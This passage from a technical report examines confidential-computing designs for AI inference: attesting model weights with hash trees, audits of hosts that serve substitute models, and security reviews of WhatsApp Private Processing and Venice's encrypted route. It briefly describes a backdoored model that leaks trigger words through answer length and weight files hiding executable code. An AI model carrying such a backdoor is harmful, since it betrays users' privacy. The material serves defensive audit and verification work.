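With a separate policy for each layer, the parties could make these choices one at a time. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* already assigns owners by layer. In the Kubernetes version, the software supplier and the operator are responsible for the guest image, the model owner and the application's owner for the workload image, and the operator and the security team for the network. The GPU driver runs inside the guest, so a new guest image can deliver a patched driver without changing the vendor's workload image.

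The VM version makes this harder. NVIDIA gives the operator a share of the responsibility for the driver there too, but the driver is inside the image that the model owner builds and signs, so the operator has to ask the model owner for a new image. Customers that patch often therefore have a good reason to prefer the Kubernetes version.

The layers aren't fully independent, though. A guest operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs, so whoever chooses the guest could expose both the weights and the prompts. The model owner and the data owner therefore each need a veto over that choice, even if the operator decides when to update. Settings that cannot expose another party's secrets, such as how long the customer keeps its health metrics, are safer to leave to one party.

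No division into layers will settle every dispute. If the vendor insists on live usage reports and the customer permits no outbound traffic, one of them has to give way. As a reasonable compromise, the TEE could sign a plain count of requests, which the customer could read but not alter, and the customer could forward it to the vendor each month. The vendor would lose some detail about how people use its model.

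### Red Hat: two checks on one machine

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with Tinfoil on a similar problem, but gives the user a larger role. The model owner packs the weights into an encrypted container image and releases the decryption key only after checking that the TEE is genuine and uncompromised. The end user checks that the TEE will run the approved model and serving code. Red Hat calls this mutual attestation, although both parties check the same TEE and neither checks the other.

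Unusually, the TEE may fetch the image and receive the key only after both checks have succeeded, so the user's approval comes before the weights load. This gives the data owner real control over whether the model loads, which NVIDIA's sequence does not. This order would work for one customer with a dedicated machine. In a service with thousands of users, someone would have to approve on behalf of them all, or one objector could keep the model from starting.

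Red Hat cites the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic to support two compulsory checks, but the user's check is optional in that paper. More importantly, Red Hat doesn't say who decides what counts as "approved software" in the user's check. If the vendor supplies that list, both checks enforce the vendor's choice. If the user writes it, the two lists can conflict, and the parties will need a way to resolve that.

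### Cohere: an independent verifier with the vendor's policy

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is a hosted service, so the machines are not in the customer's building. Cohere both supplies the vault's software and operates the service, which removes much of the conflict among the three parties. The main remaining issue is whether the customer accepts Cohere's choices.

On Intel machines, the verifier is Intel Trust Authority, an Intel service that applies a policy supplied by Cohere. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that the build pipeline produces the VM image and registers its measurements, and that the Cohere token then carries the name and hash of the policy that Intel evaluated. Intel's independence gives the customer reason to believe that the policy was applied honestly, but no reason to think it is a good policy, because Intel does not choose which Cohere software to approve.

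Cohere is also the approver on AMD machines, although the verifier there is the customer's own proxy. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU evidence on both routes. According to Intel's documentation, Intel's service forwards that evidence to NVIDIA and copies the resulting claims into its own token.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains how a customer on the AMD route can compare the hashes of the CPU and GPU policies with Cohere's signed releases, each of which is recorded in a public transparency log. The policy sets approved values for the boot chain, the kernel, the root filesystem and the rules about which containers may run, but Cohere lists no separate value for the weights.

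A customer might want to make some of the policy's judgements for itself. On the Intel route, firmware that is behind on security patches produces a warning instead of a failure, and Cohere advises customers with sensitive workloads to review it. A bank whose rules forbid unpatched firmware would need to treat that warning as a failure in its own checks. It should also ignore the green shield in Cohere's web application when deciding whether to send data, since Cohere describes the shield as informational and not tied to the customer's connection.

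## Tinfoil: giving a large weight file an identity that users can check

Tinfoil, the hosting company in Red Hat's experiment, publishes a separate hash for the weights, which Cohere does not. This works best for openly published models, because anyone can download the same files and compute the expected hash.

### One name, many versions

Many companies host the same published models, and each chooses how precisely to store the weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) for two models on the marketplace OpenRouter. The hosts advertised 16-bit weights at four endpoints, 8-bit at fifteen and 4-bit at eight, and stated no precision at the other ten. Lower precision saves space. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at four.

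The user sees the same name each time. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a name is a claim by the host, with no cryptographic evidence behind it.

### What outside tests have found

Researchers can test the claim by comparing answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used Meta's published weights for four Llama models as their reference and sent the same prompts to 31 commercial endpoints. An endpoint failed if its answers, compared position by position, differed from the reference answers more than the answers within each set differed from one another, and 11 of the 31 failed.

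In a more reassuring recent audit, 92 of 96 OpenRouter endpoints matched the model they advertised. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked each endpoint 96 questions such as "Name a color", four times each, and compared the one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. The audit cost $7.20. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, which Parikh confirmed from its token bills. Of the remaining three, one matched its advertised model with reasoning switched off. Parikh could not explain the other two, one of which was the developer's own endpoint.

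This doesn't show that hosts have become more honest since 2024, because the tests differ. Gao and colleagues' test can reject a rounded copy of the right model, while Parikh's main test only identifies which of 94 models an endpoint most resembles. Parikh also compared 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same model, and 22 differed noticeably, including 18 that still matched the advertised name.

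Resellers of closed models look much worse. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on answers from official services. It recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 answers, but between 13% and 97% of the answers from each of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three resellers that do not disclose where their access comes from, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

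A weight digest would do little for these customers, because a reseller of GPT-5 does not hold the weights and so cannot hash them. Only the model's developer, or a host the developer had entrusted with the files, could supply a digest.

### Why behaviour is a poor substitute for a hash

These tests infer the model from its answers, so an honest host can fail. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts added by hosts cause false positives in text-based tests. In simulated audits of a host that openly adds its own prompt, Mei and colleagues' test flagged the host 79% of the time with short replies and 99% with longer ones. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs only 250 requests to catch most complete substitutions, but it can also flag small changes in settings.

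In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used a finer method to test five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B. They made each endpoint always choose its most likely word, replayed the answers through their own copy of the model, and measured the disagreement. Two endpoints behaved much as expected from the precision their hosts advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference.

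Tests also miss real changes. In audits with short replies, Mei and colleagues' test flagged the eight 4-bit endpoints at most 1.3% of the time. 8-bit and 4-bit copies also passed the test in *KBF* (2026). *KBF* presents this as a strength because the test is meant to ignore ordinary serving choices. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether a test can detect a 4-bit downgrade depends on the model and the questions.

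A dishonest host can also substitute a cheaper model for one request in ten, or recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Wu and colleagues warn that a fixed set of questions cannot detect the second trick. A user who cares about the exact weights needs evidence from the machine that loads them.

### A hash tree for 140 GB

An ordinary hash, such as a 32-byte SHA-256, would identify the weights, but the operator controls the disk. If the loader hashes the file and then reads it again to load it, the operator can supply the genuine file for the first read and a different one for the second.

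A loader can avoid this by copying the whole file into protected memory, hashing that copy and using only that copy. This is sound, but the machine needs enough memory for the copy, and the loader cannot safely use any of it until it has hashed the whole file. SHA-256 also processes a file in order, so it cannot split the work across processor cores. At 2 GB a second, hashing a 140 GB file would take 70 seconds.

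A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets software check a small piece of the file on its own. Tinfoil cuts the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes (4 KiB) and hashes each block. It packs those hashes into new 4 KiB blocks, 128 to a block, and hashes these in turn, until a single root hash remains. For 140 GB:

blocks of weights: 140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million

hashes of those blocks: 34.2 million × 32 bytes ≈ 1.09 GB

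hash blocks at each level: 267,029 → 2,087 → 17 → 1

whole tree: 269,134 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 1.10 GB

The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the weights, which matches Tinfoil's measurement. Only the 32-byte root hash has to be in the attestation. The rest can be stored on the operator's disk, because any change to it would produce a different root.

To check one block, software hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. It then checks the block that contains that hash, and continues up to the root. In this example, it hashes five blocks, or 20 KiB, instead of 140 GB.

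A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity does this whenever a program reads from the disk. If a block matches, the kernel passes it on; otherwise the program gets a read error. The kernel checks the same copy that it hands over, so the operator can't swap the data in between. The serving program needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use standard vLLM, which is popular and open source.

In Tinfoil's tests on a fast drive, loading a model for the first time took about 80% longer with these checks. At that rate, a 28-second load (140 GB at 5 GB a second) would take roughly 50 seconds. The checks don't slow the model once it has loaded, because it then runs from GPU memory. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to speed up the checked reads by about 35%.

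Linux can also build a separate tree for each file, as the kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes. A model in 30 files would then have 30 digests, which would have to be linked in some way to identify the whole model. Tinfoil's single root covers the whole disk image, including the file names and the model's configuration files.

### From a published model to a running server

Tinfoil's open-source packaging tool, Modelwrap, starts from one exact revision of a model on Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their weights. It downloads the files, compares them with the site's checksums, packs them into a read-only disk image, and computes the root hash. Anyone can repeat these steps, which took about four minutes for the 183 GB of GPT-OSS-120B and thirteen minutes for the 554 GB of Kimi K2.

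Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) fixes the versions of the programs that build the image to keep the result reproducible. When the server starts, it uses fixed or attested values for block sizes and other settings and ignores those recorded on the weight disk, because the operator could have tampered with the disk.

The root hash goes into the configuration file that Tinfoil ties to the launch measurement:

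weights → root hash → configuration file → kernel command line → launch measurement

Changing the weights therefore changes the launch measurement. For each release, an automated workflow on GitHub computes the expected measurements, signs them and records them in a public transparency log run by Sigstore, an open-source signing project.

### The check before a prompt leaves

Like Cohere's proxy, Tinfoil's client software checks the attestation before sending a prompt. It takes the expected measurements from the signed release.

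Tinfoil's shared service adds a router that runs in its own TEE. The client checks the router, and the router checks the machine that runs the model. The router's measured code contains a table that links each model name to a public code repository, so Tinfoil cannot link a name to a different repository without changing the router's measurement.

The table doesn't contain the root hash, however, and the router accepts the latest release from the repository. Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights under the same model name, and both the router and an ordinary client would accept it. The change would be public, so Tinfoil could not hide it from anyone who was watching. But Tinfoil remains the approver, and a user who wants one particular set of weights has more to do:

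1. Check the router, then use the verified connection to read its list of models and releases.
2. Find the root hash and the Hugging Face revision in that release's configuration.
3. Run Modelwrap on that revision and compare the root hashes.

The user has to repeat the comparison for each new release. A bank could automate this, but most people will rely on somebody else to do it, and Tinfoil's documentation does not name anyone who does.

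### Three ways to bind weights to an attestation

Tinfoil puts the root hash in the boot settings. Other services could hard-code a digest in the measured image, or have approved code measure the weights later.

| Where the identity of the weights sits | What the verifier must trust, besides the hardware | What happens if the weights are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A digest in the measured image, which the loader checks | The loader hashes the same bytes that it goes on to use | The loader refuses to start the model |
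| A root hash in the measured boot settings | The kernel checks every read, and the serving code takes its weights from that disk | The read fails |
| A runtime measurement by approved code | The code hashes what it loads and records the result before using it | The model runs, and only a verifier that examines the record will notice |

With a digest in the image, each launch measurement identifies one model, so verification is simple. But every new model needs a new image and a new entry on the approved list, even if the code has not changed.

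Boot settings let many models share an image, so the verifier's comparison has to cover the settings too. Imamura describes a variant in which the host puts the hash of a policy into a separate field of the attestation when it starts the VM. Code inside the VM then rejects any policy that does not match the hash. The launch measurement is the same for every policy, so a verifier that does not also check the separate field will accept any policy the host chooses.

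The kernel's dm-verity checks apply only to data read from the protected disk, so they would not stop the serving code from downloading another model over the network. The verifier therefore also has to trust the serving code and its start command, which is a good reason for Tinfoil to fix both the container and the weights in one configuration file.

A runtime measurement suits a service that changes models without restarting. Linux can log the files that a VM opens, with their hashes, and extend a protected register with each entry. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the log to check that they match, then decides whether the logged files are acceptable. Logging the wrong model does not stop it from running, though, and a client's check does not cover models loaded later. The client has to check again, or the service has to close its connections whenever it loads new weights.

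Tinfoil's choice seems the best of these for a public service with a short list of models. It blocks the wrong weights without relying on the user to notice them, and it doesn't require a new image for each model.

### Signing the weights

A digest identifies files, but it takes a signature to show who approved them. Google (2025) explains that this matters for AI models because nobody can usefully inspect a collection of weights, so an attacker who alters them can do a great deal of harm.

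In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published its Model Signing specification. Large models usually come in many files, so the signer makes and signs a manifest that lists each file's name and hash. A user's software hashes the files, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. For a model in 30 files, the hashes take up 960 bytes. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine genuine files from two versions.

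The signer can use a conventional key, which may have to stay secret for years. Anyone who steals it can approve weights in the owner's name, so careful companies keep these keys in dedicated hardware that signs without revealing them. With Sigstore, the signer instead proves its identity through an existing account or an automated workflow, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, signs with a temporary key, and discards the key. A public log records the signature.

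Tinfoil signs its releases through a GitHub workflow. This removes the long-lived signing key, but an attacker who takes over the account or workflow can still sign. Anyone who can trigger the workflow with a new configuration can therefore approve new weights.

Withdrawing a signed model is awkward with either method. If the owner revokes a stolen key, users may no longer know which of its signatures to trust, unless reliable timestamps show which came before the theft. A Sigstore certificate will already have expired, and signatures made with it are meant to remain valid. A verifier that accepts any correctly signed model will therefore keep accepting models the developer has withdrawn. To prevent this, the verifier needs an up-to-date list of approved digests. Tinfoil's router gets a similar result by accepting only the latest release.

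Tinfoil decided against relying on signed files alone, because a malicious operator could alter the disk after the signature check. A hash tree detects such changes, but it does not show that the developer approved the files. Modelwrap relies on the Hugging Face revision to link the files to the developer, so an attacker who took over the developer's Hugging Face account could publish altered weights under the right name. If the developer also signed a manifest with a key kept outside that account, Modelwrap could check the signature before building the tree.

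### When the same model has a different hash

A hash depends on the exact bytes, so it can change even when the model stays the same. Resharding, which divides the same weights among a different number of files, changes the manifest and the disk image. So does converting the files to another format, even if every number is preserved exactly. Modelwrap also mixes the model's name and revision into its hashes, so identical files published under another name get a different root.

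Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and merging an adapter into the base model both change the weight values. A verifier that has only two digests cannot distinguish these changes from a harmless resharding.

Extending an approval from the original weights to a converted version requires evidence of how one set of files became the other. For public weights, anyone can repeat the conversion if the tool produces the same bytes each time. For private weights, a TEE could run the conversion and sign the digests of the input and output. Imamura describes builds that link source code to a compiled program in this way, and the same approach should work for weights. Without such a record, a new digest must be approved separately.

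A safety test of one version of a model may not hold for another, even a more precise one, so it would be a mistake to approve every quantized copy on the assumption that rounding is harmless. *HindsightBench* (2026) ran the same set of tests on Qwen3.6-27B at three precisions. The 4-bit results were consistent with the 8-bit baseline, but the 16-bit results were not.

When the digest matches, the user still has to check the launch arguments. A signature shows who approved the bytes, but a developer can sign a model that has a hidden fault, so somebody still has to test how the model behaves. If testers publish the root hash with their results, later users can at least confirm that a service has loaded the tested files.

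## WhatsApp's Private Processing: settings that escaped the measurement

A service can measure its weights and serving code correctly and still read unmeasured inputs at start-up, such as a settings file or a description of the hardware. Some of these inputs can change what the software does, even if they look harmless. In 2025, two security companies found several such inputs in Private Processing, the system Meta built to offer AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages.

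WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so normally only the phones in a conversation can read them. Phones can't run the models that some of these features need, so when a user asks for a summary, the app sends the messages to a TEE in Meta's data centre. Meta owns the models, runs the machines and writes the app, so the design has to protect users from Meta's staff, including engineers who have access to the machines.

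### What the app checks before it sends a message

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company last revised on October 20, 2026, describes the route a request takes. An outside relay hides the user's network address while Meta's systems pick a machine, so an engineer who had tampered with one machine could not easily steer a chosen person to it. The machine runs an orchestrator, a confidential VM that receives the request and passes it to other confidential VMs that run the models. Before the app sends any messages, it checks that:

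- a genuine AMD chip signed the attestation;
- the attestation covers the app's own nonce and the public key for this connection;
- the chip's firmware is recent enough and its security settings are the required ones;
- each required piece of software or data has a transparency proof, a signature from the internet company Cloudflare showing that Meta entered its hash in a log;
- each proof belongs to the right section of the log, which Meta calls a namespace, and has not expired;
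- nothing in the attestation is on Meta's revocation list.

The app contains AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions, the required settings and Cloudflare's public key, but not the hashes of approved software. It accepts any hash that Cloudflare has signed in the right namespace, so Meta can release a new server image every week without updating the app. In effect, the approved list is every hash Meta has logged there and has not revoked or allowed to expire.

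The app checks the orchestrator, which checks the VMs that run the models. An orchestrator with outdated rules might accept a VM that the app would reject. To prevent this, the app sends the current time, its minimum firmware versions and its trusted log keys with each request. The orchestrator then applies the stricter of the app's rules and its own.

### Loading the rest of the software

Like Tinfoil, Meta starts with a small base image and adds the model later. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and a set of start-up files. The start-up files contain the hash of the main disk, which holds a program called the package loader.

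The host, the ordinary computer that runs the VM, puts the serving code, model and prompts in a shared folder with their transparency proofs. Software in the VM hashes each item and loads it only if the proof is valid. The VM then includes the proofs in its attestation. The VM loads the container with the serving code only at boot, and Meta has to restart the VM to change it, so nobody can swap the container after the check.

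Meta lists twelve namespaces. One is for a list of trending topics, which is plain data but could presumably influence an answer.

### Two reviews before launch

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review from February 3 to 28, 2025, with access to the source code and to deployed machines. The final report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025), dated August 26, describes 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. By then Meta had fixed 16 and partly fixed four. The remaining eight were of low severity or informational.

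NCC Group, another security company, spent 115 person-days on a separate review in the first half of 2025. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and had not yet fixed the last.

### Settings and hardware tables from the host

Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. A few can make the system load extra code. Hess and colleagues found that the VMs read some of these variables from an unmeasured disk that the host supplied. Someone who controlled the host could have used one to run their own code inside the TEE with full privileges. The launch measurement would have stayed the same, so the app would have accepted the VM and sent it messages.

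The VMs now accept only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, so it can't contain the slash that a full file path needs. Hess and colleagues marked the issue as resolved. The host still supplies files, some at boot and some while the VM is running, but according to Meta, software inside the VM validates each one before copying it into the VM's memory.

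The host also supplied the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. The tables were not part of the VM's initial memory, so AMD's chip did not hash them. A malicious host could have described a fake device whose program read or changed the VM's memory, and the attestation would again have looked normal.

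Meta replaced the VM's boot firmware with a modified version of Stage 0, from Google's Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes a hash of the expected tables, and the firmware checks the tables the host provides against it. If the host changes the tables, they fail the check, and if it changes the expected hash, the launch measurement changes. Hess and colleagues marked this issue as resolved as well, and the check is still part of the design in 2026. They also advised Meta to publish the tables.

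Similarly, the VMs switched on the GPUs' confidential mode but did not check their attestations, so the host could have presented a fake GPU that recorded everything it received. Each VM now checks its GPUs at boot and shuts down if a check fails.

In the other review, Bakos Lang and colleagues found more inputs of this kind. The VM set up network connections it didn't need whenever the host offered them, which could have let private data leak. Meta fixed this. The reviewers also found configuration parameters that were missing from the attestation report.

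### Model files that could run code

Pickle is a Python file format for saving almost any kind of object. It is convenient for models, but a pickle file can contain code that runs when a program loads it. In early 2025, Meta's VMs loaded their weights from pickle files without blocking such code.

A hash check would not have solved this, because a malicious engineer could have hidden code in a weight file before Meta logged the file's hash, and the file would then have matched. Whoever approved the file would have thought it contained only numbers, when it also contained code that could send out users' messages.

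Meta planned to let outside reviewers inspect its private models under confidentiality agreements. Hess and colleagues doubted this would be enough, because attackers can disguise code in a model file to make it harder to spot than in ordinary source code. But they rated the issue as informational, their lowest level.

Meta then moved its models to vLLM, the serving program that Tinfoil uses. It now stores the weights as safetensors, a format designed to exclude any code that could run on loading. The reviewers marked the issue as resolved, and Meta says it now loads all models in a weights-only format.

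Meta had not fixed a related problem when Trail of Bits finished. A private model or set of prompts may consist of several files. Meta hashed the contents of each file, put these hashes in the alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed the result:

digest = SHA256(SHA256(first file) ‖ SHA256(second file))

The formula leaves out the file names, so an insider could rename the files without changing the digest, as long as they stayed in the same order. The server might then use the prompt for short conversations on long ones. The OpenSSF manifest avoids this by listing each file's name beside its hash. Meta replied that private files could not run code and that its internal controls made the attack harder. This reasonably addresses the worst case, in which a renamed file takes over the VM, but the server could still use the wrong prompt.

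A model can compromise privacy even if it contains no code. Hess and colleagues describe one trained to give unusually long answers when certain words appear in a conversation. Encryption hides the text of an answer but not its length, so someone watching the network could tell that a user had mentioned one of the words. Meta agreed that this was possible but considered the impact low, because the attack would reveal very little about users the attacker could not identify.

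Web search lets the model send words out of the TEE more directly. When a question needs recent information, a model in the TEE writes a search query based on the user's prompt, and the TEE sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which forward it to a search engine. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. But Meta keeps the model and its instructions private, so outside researchers cannot examine what determines which words leave the TEE.

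### Images that outsiders could not rebuild

The VM images combined public Linux packages with programs that Meta had compiled itself. An engineer had compiled the boot firmware by hand, and the build process fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues point out that changing a single instruction in one program could create a backdoor.

The reviewers tested the system against a standard they call "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may get in as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. The images they first saw did not meet it. A single engineer could have slipped altered firmware into a routine update, and Meta would have logged the resulting hash as usual. The reviewers thought it highly unlikely that anyone would ever notice, even inside Meta.

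Meta now builds the images automatically. Every program in them comes either from source code with a recorded history or from a list of files with known hashes. This makes it much harder for one employee to act alone. It helps outsiders less because the builds were still not reproducible. The reviewers therefore marked the issue as only partly resolved.

In 2025 Meta said it was working towards reproducible builds. In its October 2026 paper, Meta commits to releasing the compiled programs and describes a build process that requires review by more than one party. Users must still take Meta's word about the source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues similarly wrote that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour in anything that isn't open source, and they recommended open code and reproducible builds for every component.

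### A rule for inputs, and five examples

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 7, 2026) draws a general rule from the environment variables and the ACPI tables. Anything a TEE loads must either be measured or be treated as potentially hostile.

Meta's fix for the environment variables is a useful middle course, in which measured code accepts only input values that engineers know are safe. If an input can change how the service behaves, engineers should measure it, restrict it, or write code that remains safe whatever the host supplies. Measuring an input only makes changes to it visible, so, as with the pickle files, someone still has to understand what they are approving.

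Here is how the rule might apply to five settings of a model server.

| Setting | What a hostile value could do | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Load extra code or switch off a safeguard | Accept only named variables, each with a narrow range of values |
| Plugin path (where to find add-on code) | Run a program that the host chose | Keep plugins in the measured image and ignore paths from the host |
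| Model path (where to find the weights) | Substitute a different model | Let the host choose the location, but check the digest of the weights and refuse formats that can run code |
| Port (the number at which a program accepts connections) | Expose an internal interface or make the service unreachable | Fix it in the measured configuration |
| Batch size (how many requests the model processes together) | Exhaust the memory or slightly change the answers | Accept whole numbers within a tested range |

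The two paths need different treatment from the port and the batch size. A path only points to a file, so checking its characters achieves little, and the server has to check the file's contents. If the approved list contains several models, the attestation should also report which one the server loaded.

Batch size matters less for privacy. A host that wants to stop the service can switch the machine off, so the limit on batch size mainly prevents accidents. Batch size can still affect evaluation results, because a GPU may round numbers differently when it processes more requests at once. Anyone who wants to reproduce a safety test's exact results should ask for the measurement to include batch size.

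Whichever treatment engineers choose, they need to test it with bad inputs. Trail of Bits thinks such tests could have caught many of the issues in Private Processing. In one test, Hess and colleagues altered a private file so that it no longer matched its logged digest. The program that checked the file reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway, and a user could not have known. Meta has since changed the start-up order so that the service fails closed.

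### Who approves a new release?

Meta decides which releases may run. It stores a copy of each release and sends the hash to Cloudflare, which adds it to the log and returns a signature. The signature shows that Meta logged the release and when, but not that Cloudflare examined it. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so users are protected mostly by the damage Cloudflare would do to its own reputation if it helped Meta cheat. Users can stop using the AI features but can't reject a particular release.

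At first, even Meta had less control over approvals than it intended. The app did not check the namespace of a transparency proof, so it would have accepted a proof from a test log that nobody monitored. Any engineer who could add an entry to that log could therefore act as an approver for real users. The app now accepts only proofs from the orchestrator service's namespace. Hess and colleagues also recommended requiring two people from separate teams, one of them responsible for security, to approve every log entry.

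Both reviews found that approvals also lasted forever, which would have let an attacker start an old image with a known security hole. Approvals now expire after weeks for the base image and months for a model. To withdraw an image or model sooner, Meta adds it to the revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each copy of the list is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest host could keep showing an older copy for up to a day.

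### What an outside researcher can check

Anyone can fetch the log's recent entries from Cloudflare. Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can also obtain the compiled programs, run them in conditions close to the real service's, and compare their hashes with the log. A WhatsApp user can turn on reports in the app and export the attestation, the digests and Cloudflare's signature for each request. A researcher can use such a report to confirm that the software that handled that user's messages is in the public log.

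Researchers can see that the digest of a model or system prompt has changed, but not what changed in the model or prompt itself. They may also receive the compiled programs late. If a release fixes a security hole that another company has not yet announced, Meta may hold it back from them, typically for up to 90 days. In 2025 a base image expired after three weeks, so a held-back image could have served users and expired before any outsider saw it. Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta commit to a maximum delay and pay an independent reviewer to examine any release it has to hold back.

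The log is weaker than the one Tinfoil uses. Its entries are not cryptographically linked, so Cloudflare could give two researchers different versions of the log, and they would have to compare every entry to find out. Cloudflare and Meta would have to collude to exploit this. Meta said in 2025 that future versions would not depend on trusting any particular outside company, but in October 2026 it still described the log as simple.

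Meta also logs the identities of the AMD chips it has authorised. Researchers can search this log for chips whose keys are known to have leaked, which helps defend against attacks such as TEE.fail. They can't tell from the log whether a chip is in Meta's data centre or whether somebody has tampered with it.

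## Venice's private inference route and the CORDE prototype: logs, telemetry and debug settings

In WhatsApp's Private Processing, the measurement did not cover the dangerous settings. A service can also expose prompts through settings that the hardware has measured correctly. If the approved configuration turns on detailed logging, the service will pass every check and still log the prompts.

This can happen without anyone meaning harm. When a request fails, engineers want to see what was in it, and the quickest way is to make the program record more.

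### How prompts get out of a TEE

Many hosts run their models with vLLM on Linux, alongside standard monitoring tools. These are the settings to look for in such a system, although option names change between versions.

| Channel | What can leave | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | Prompts and answers | In vLLM, `--enable-log-requests` with the log level set to DEBUG; `--enable-log-outputs` adds the answers |
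| Error trace | The part of a request that the program failed to process | A debug log level, or an error handler that prints the request |
| Crash dump | The program's memory, including other users' prompts | Linux's size limit for core dumps, and `kernel.core_pattern`, which sets where they go |
| Metrics label | Short text attached to a count, such as a user's name | Custom labels on the page that a monitoring system reads |
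| Tracing | A timeline of each request, sometimes with its text | In vLLM, `--otlp-traces-endpoint`; separate tracing tools have options that capture messages |
| Remote shell | Anything an administrator can read | An SSH server with an authorised key, or permission to run commands in a container |
| Persistent cache | Stored results from earlier prompts | Options that save the model's cache to disk or share it between users |

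vLLM's own metrics and traces consist mostly of counts and timings, and become dangerous when somebody adds a label containing a user's text. Error traces are harder to control because error messages often quote the input that caused them. A program that cannot read a date may print the whole line where it expected one.

The cache holds intermediate results that the model can reuse when another request begins with the same text. If users share it, an unusually quick answer can reveal that somebody else has sent the same words. Shiina and colleagues' prototype gives each user a separate cache. It also makes the server's main disk read-only and keeps temporary files in memory, so the server does not write unencrypted prompts to the host's disk.

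### The Venice route, hop by hop

Venice sells access to many AI models and markets itself on privacy. Venice's *Privacy* describes four modes. In Anonymous mode, Venice hides the user's identity from the company that runs the model, but that company can read the prompt. Private mode relies on contracts that forbid keeping prompts. TEE mode runs the model in protected hardware. In end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) mode, the user's software also encrypts the prompt before sending it.

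*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Juraj Bednar, August 11, 2026) examines the E2EE mode. Bednar maintains an open-source proxy that encrypts prompts for this mode. Five days earlier, Bednar posted a summary of the findings on the social network Nostr (Juraj, 2026).

| Hop | Who runs it | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy on the user's computer | The user | Everything |
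| Venice's API | Venice | Encrypted prompts, plus account and billing details |
| Gateway, a confidential VM on Intel TDX | Phala, a confidential-computing company | The prompt in plain text |
| Inference router | Phala, by Bednar's account | The prompt in plain text |
| GPU node | Phala, by Bednar's account | The prompt in plain text |

The user's proxy checks only the gateway. The gateway's code checks the router's attestation and ties its connection to the key in that attestation, much as Tinfoil's router checks the machines behind it. The gateway also signs a receipt containing a hash of the router's evidence. Bednar downloaded that evidence and confirmed it was genuine.

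Some Venice models take another route. Andrew Miller's public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests about twenty private inference services every day. In May 2026 it listed a different company, NEAR AI, behind one of Venice's encrypted models.

### What the approved settings allowed

Bednar's most serious finding was that the gateway may have allowed remote logins. It ran a development version of its operating system, with an SSH server and a serial console switched on, and its start-up script could install an SSH key for root, the account with full privileges. The operator supplies any such key as an encrypted secret, so the attestation does not show whether there is one. If one was installed, anyone holding the matching private key could log in and read every prompt that passed through.

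The dashboard had reported the same arrangement in May on the models that Phala hosted for another service, RedPill. There, the hardware measured the script that installs the key, so a verifier could see that the script could let someone in, but not whether it had. The safe response is to reject any image with such a script unless the image has no SSH server. According to the dashboard, Phala could fix the problem by switching to the production image, which has no SSH server and disables logins.

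The gateway's measured settings also allowed debug error logging and public logs, which people outside the TEE can read. Bednar warns that the error logs could expose fragments of failed requests. Attestation worked here because anyone could inspect the settings, but whoever approves the hash has to read them.

The gateway compiled its program each time it started. The attestation identified the source code but not the compiled program, and the build used an unmeasured cache that survived restarts. Someone who could alter the cache might therefore change the program without changing the source code's hash. Phala also had not published the development image, so outsiders could not rebuild it to see what it contained.

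Phala's gateway can refuse to forward a prompt if the next machine fails its check, but this setting was off at the address Venice's traffic used. The gateway would send the prompt anyway and record the failure in the receipt, so the user would learn of the problem too late. A client can normally ask the gateway to turn the refusal on, but Venice's API rejected that request as invalid. The gateway also did not publish the nonce it sent to the router, so a user could not rule out that the router's evidence was an old copy.

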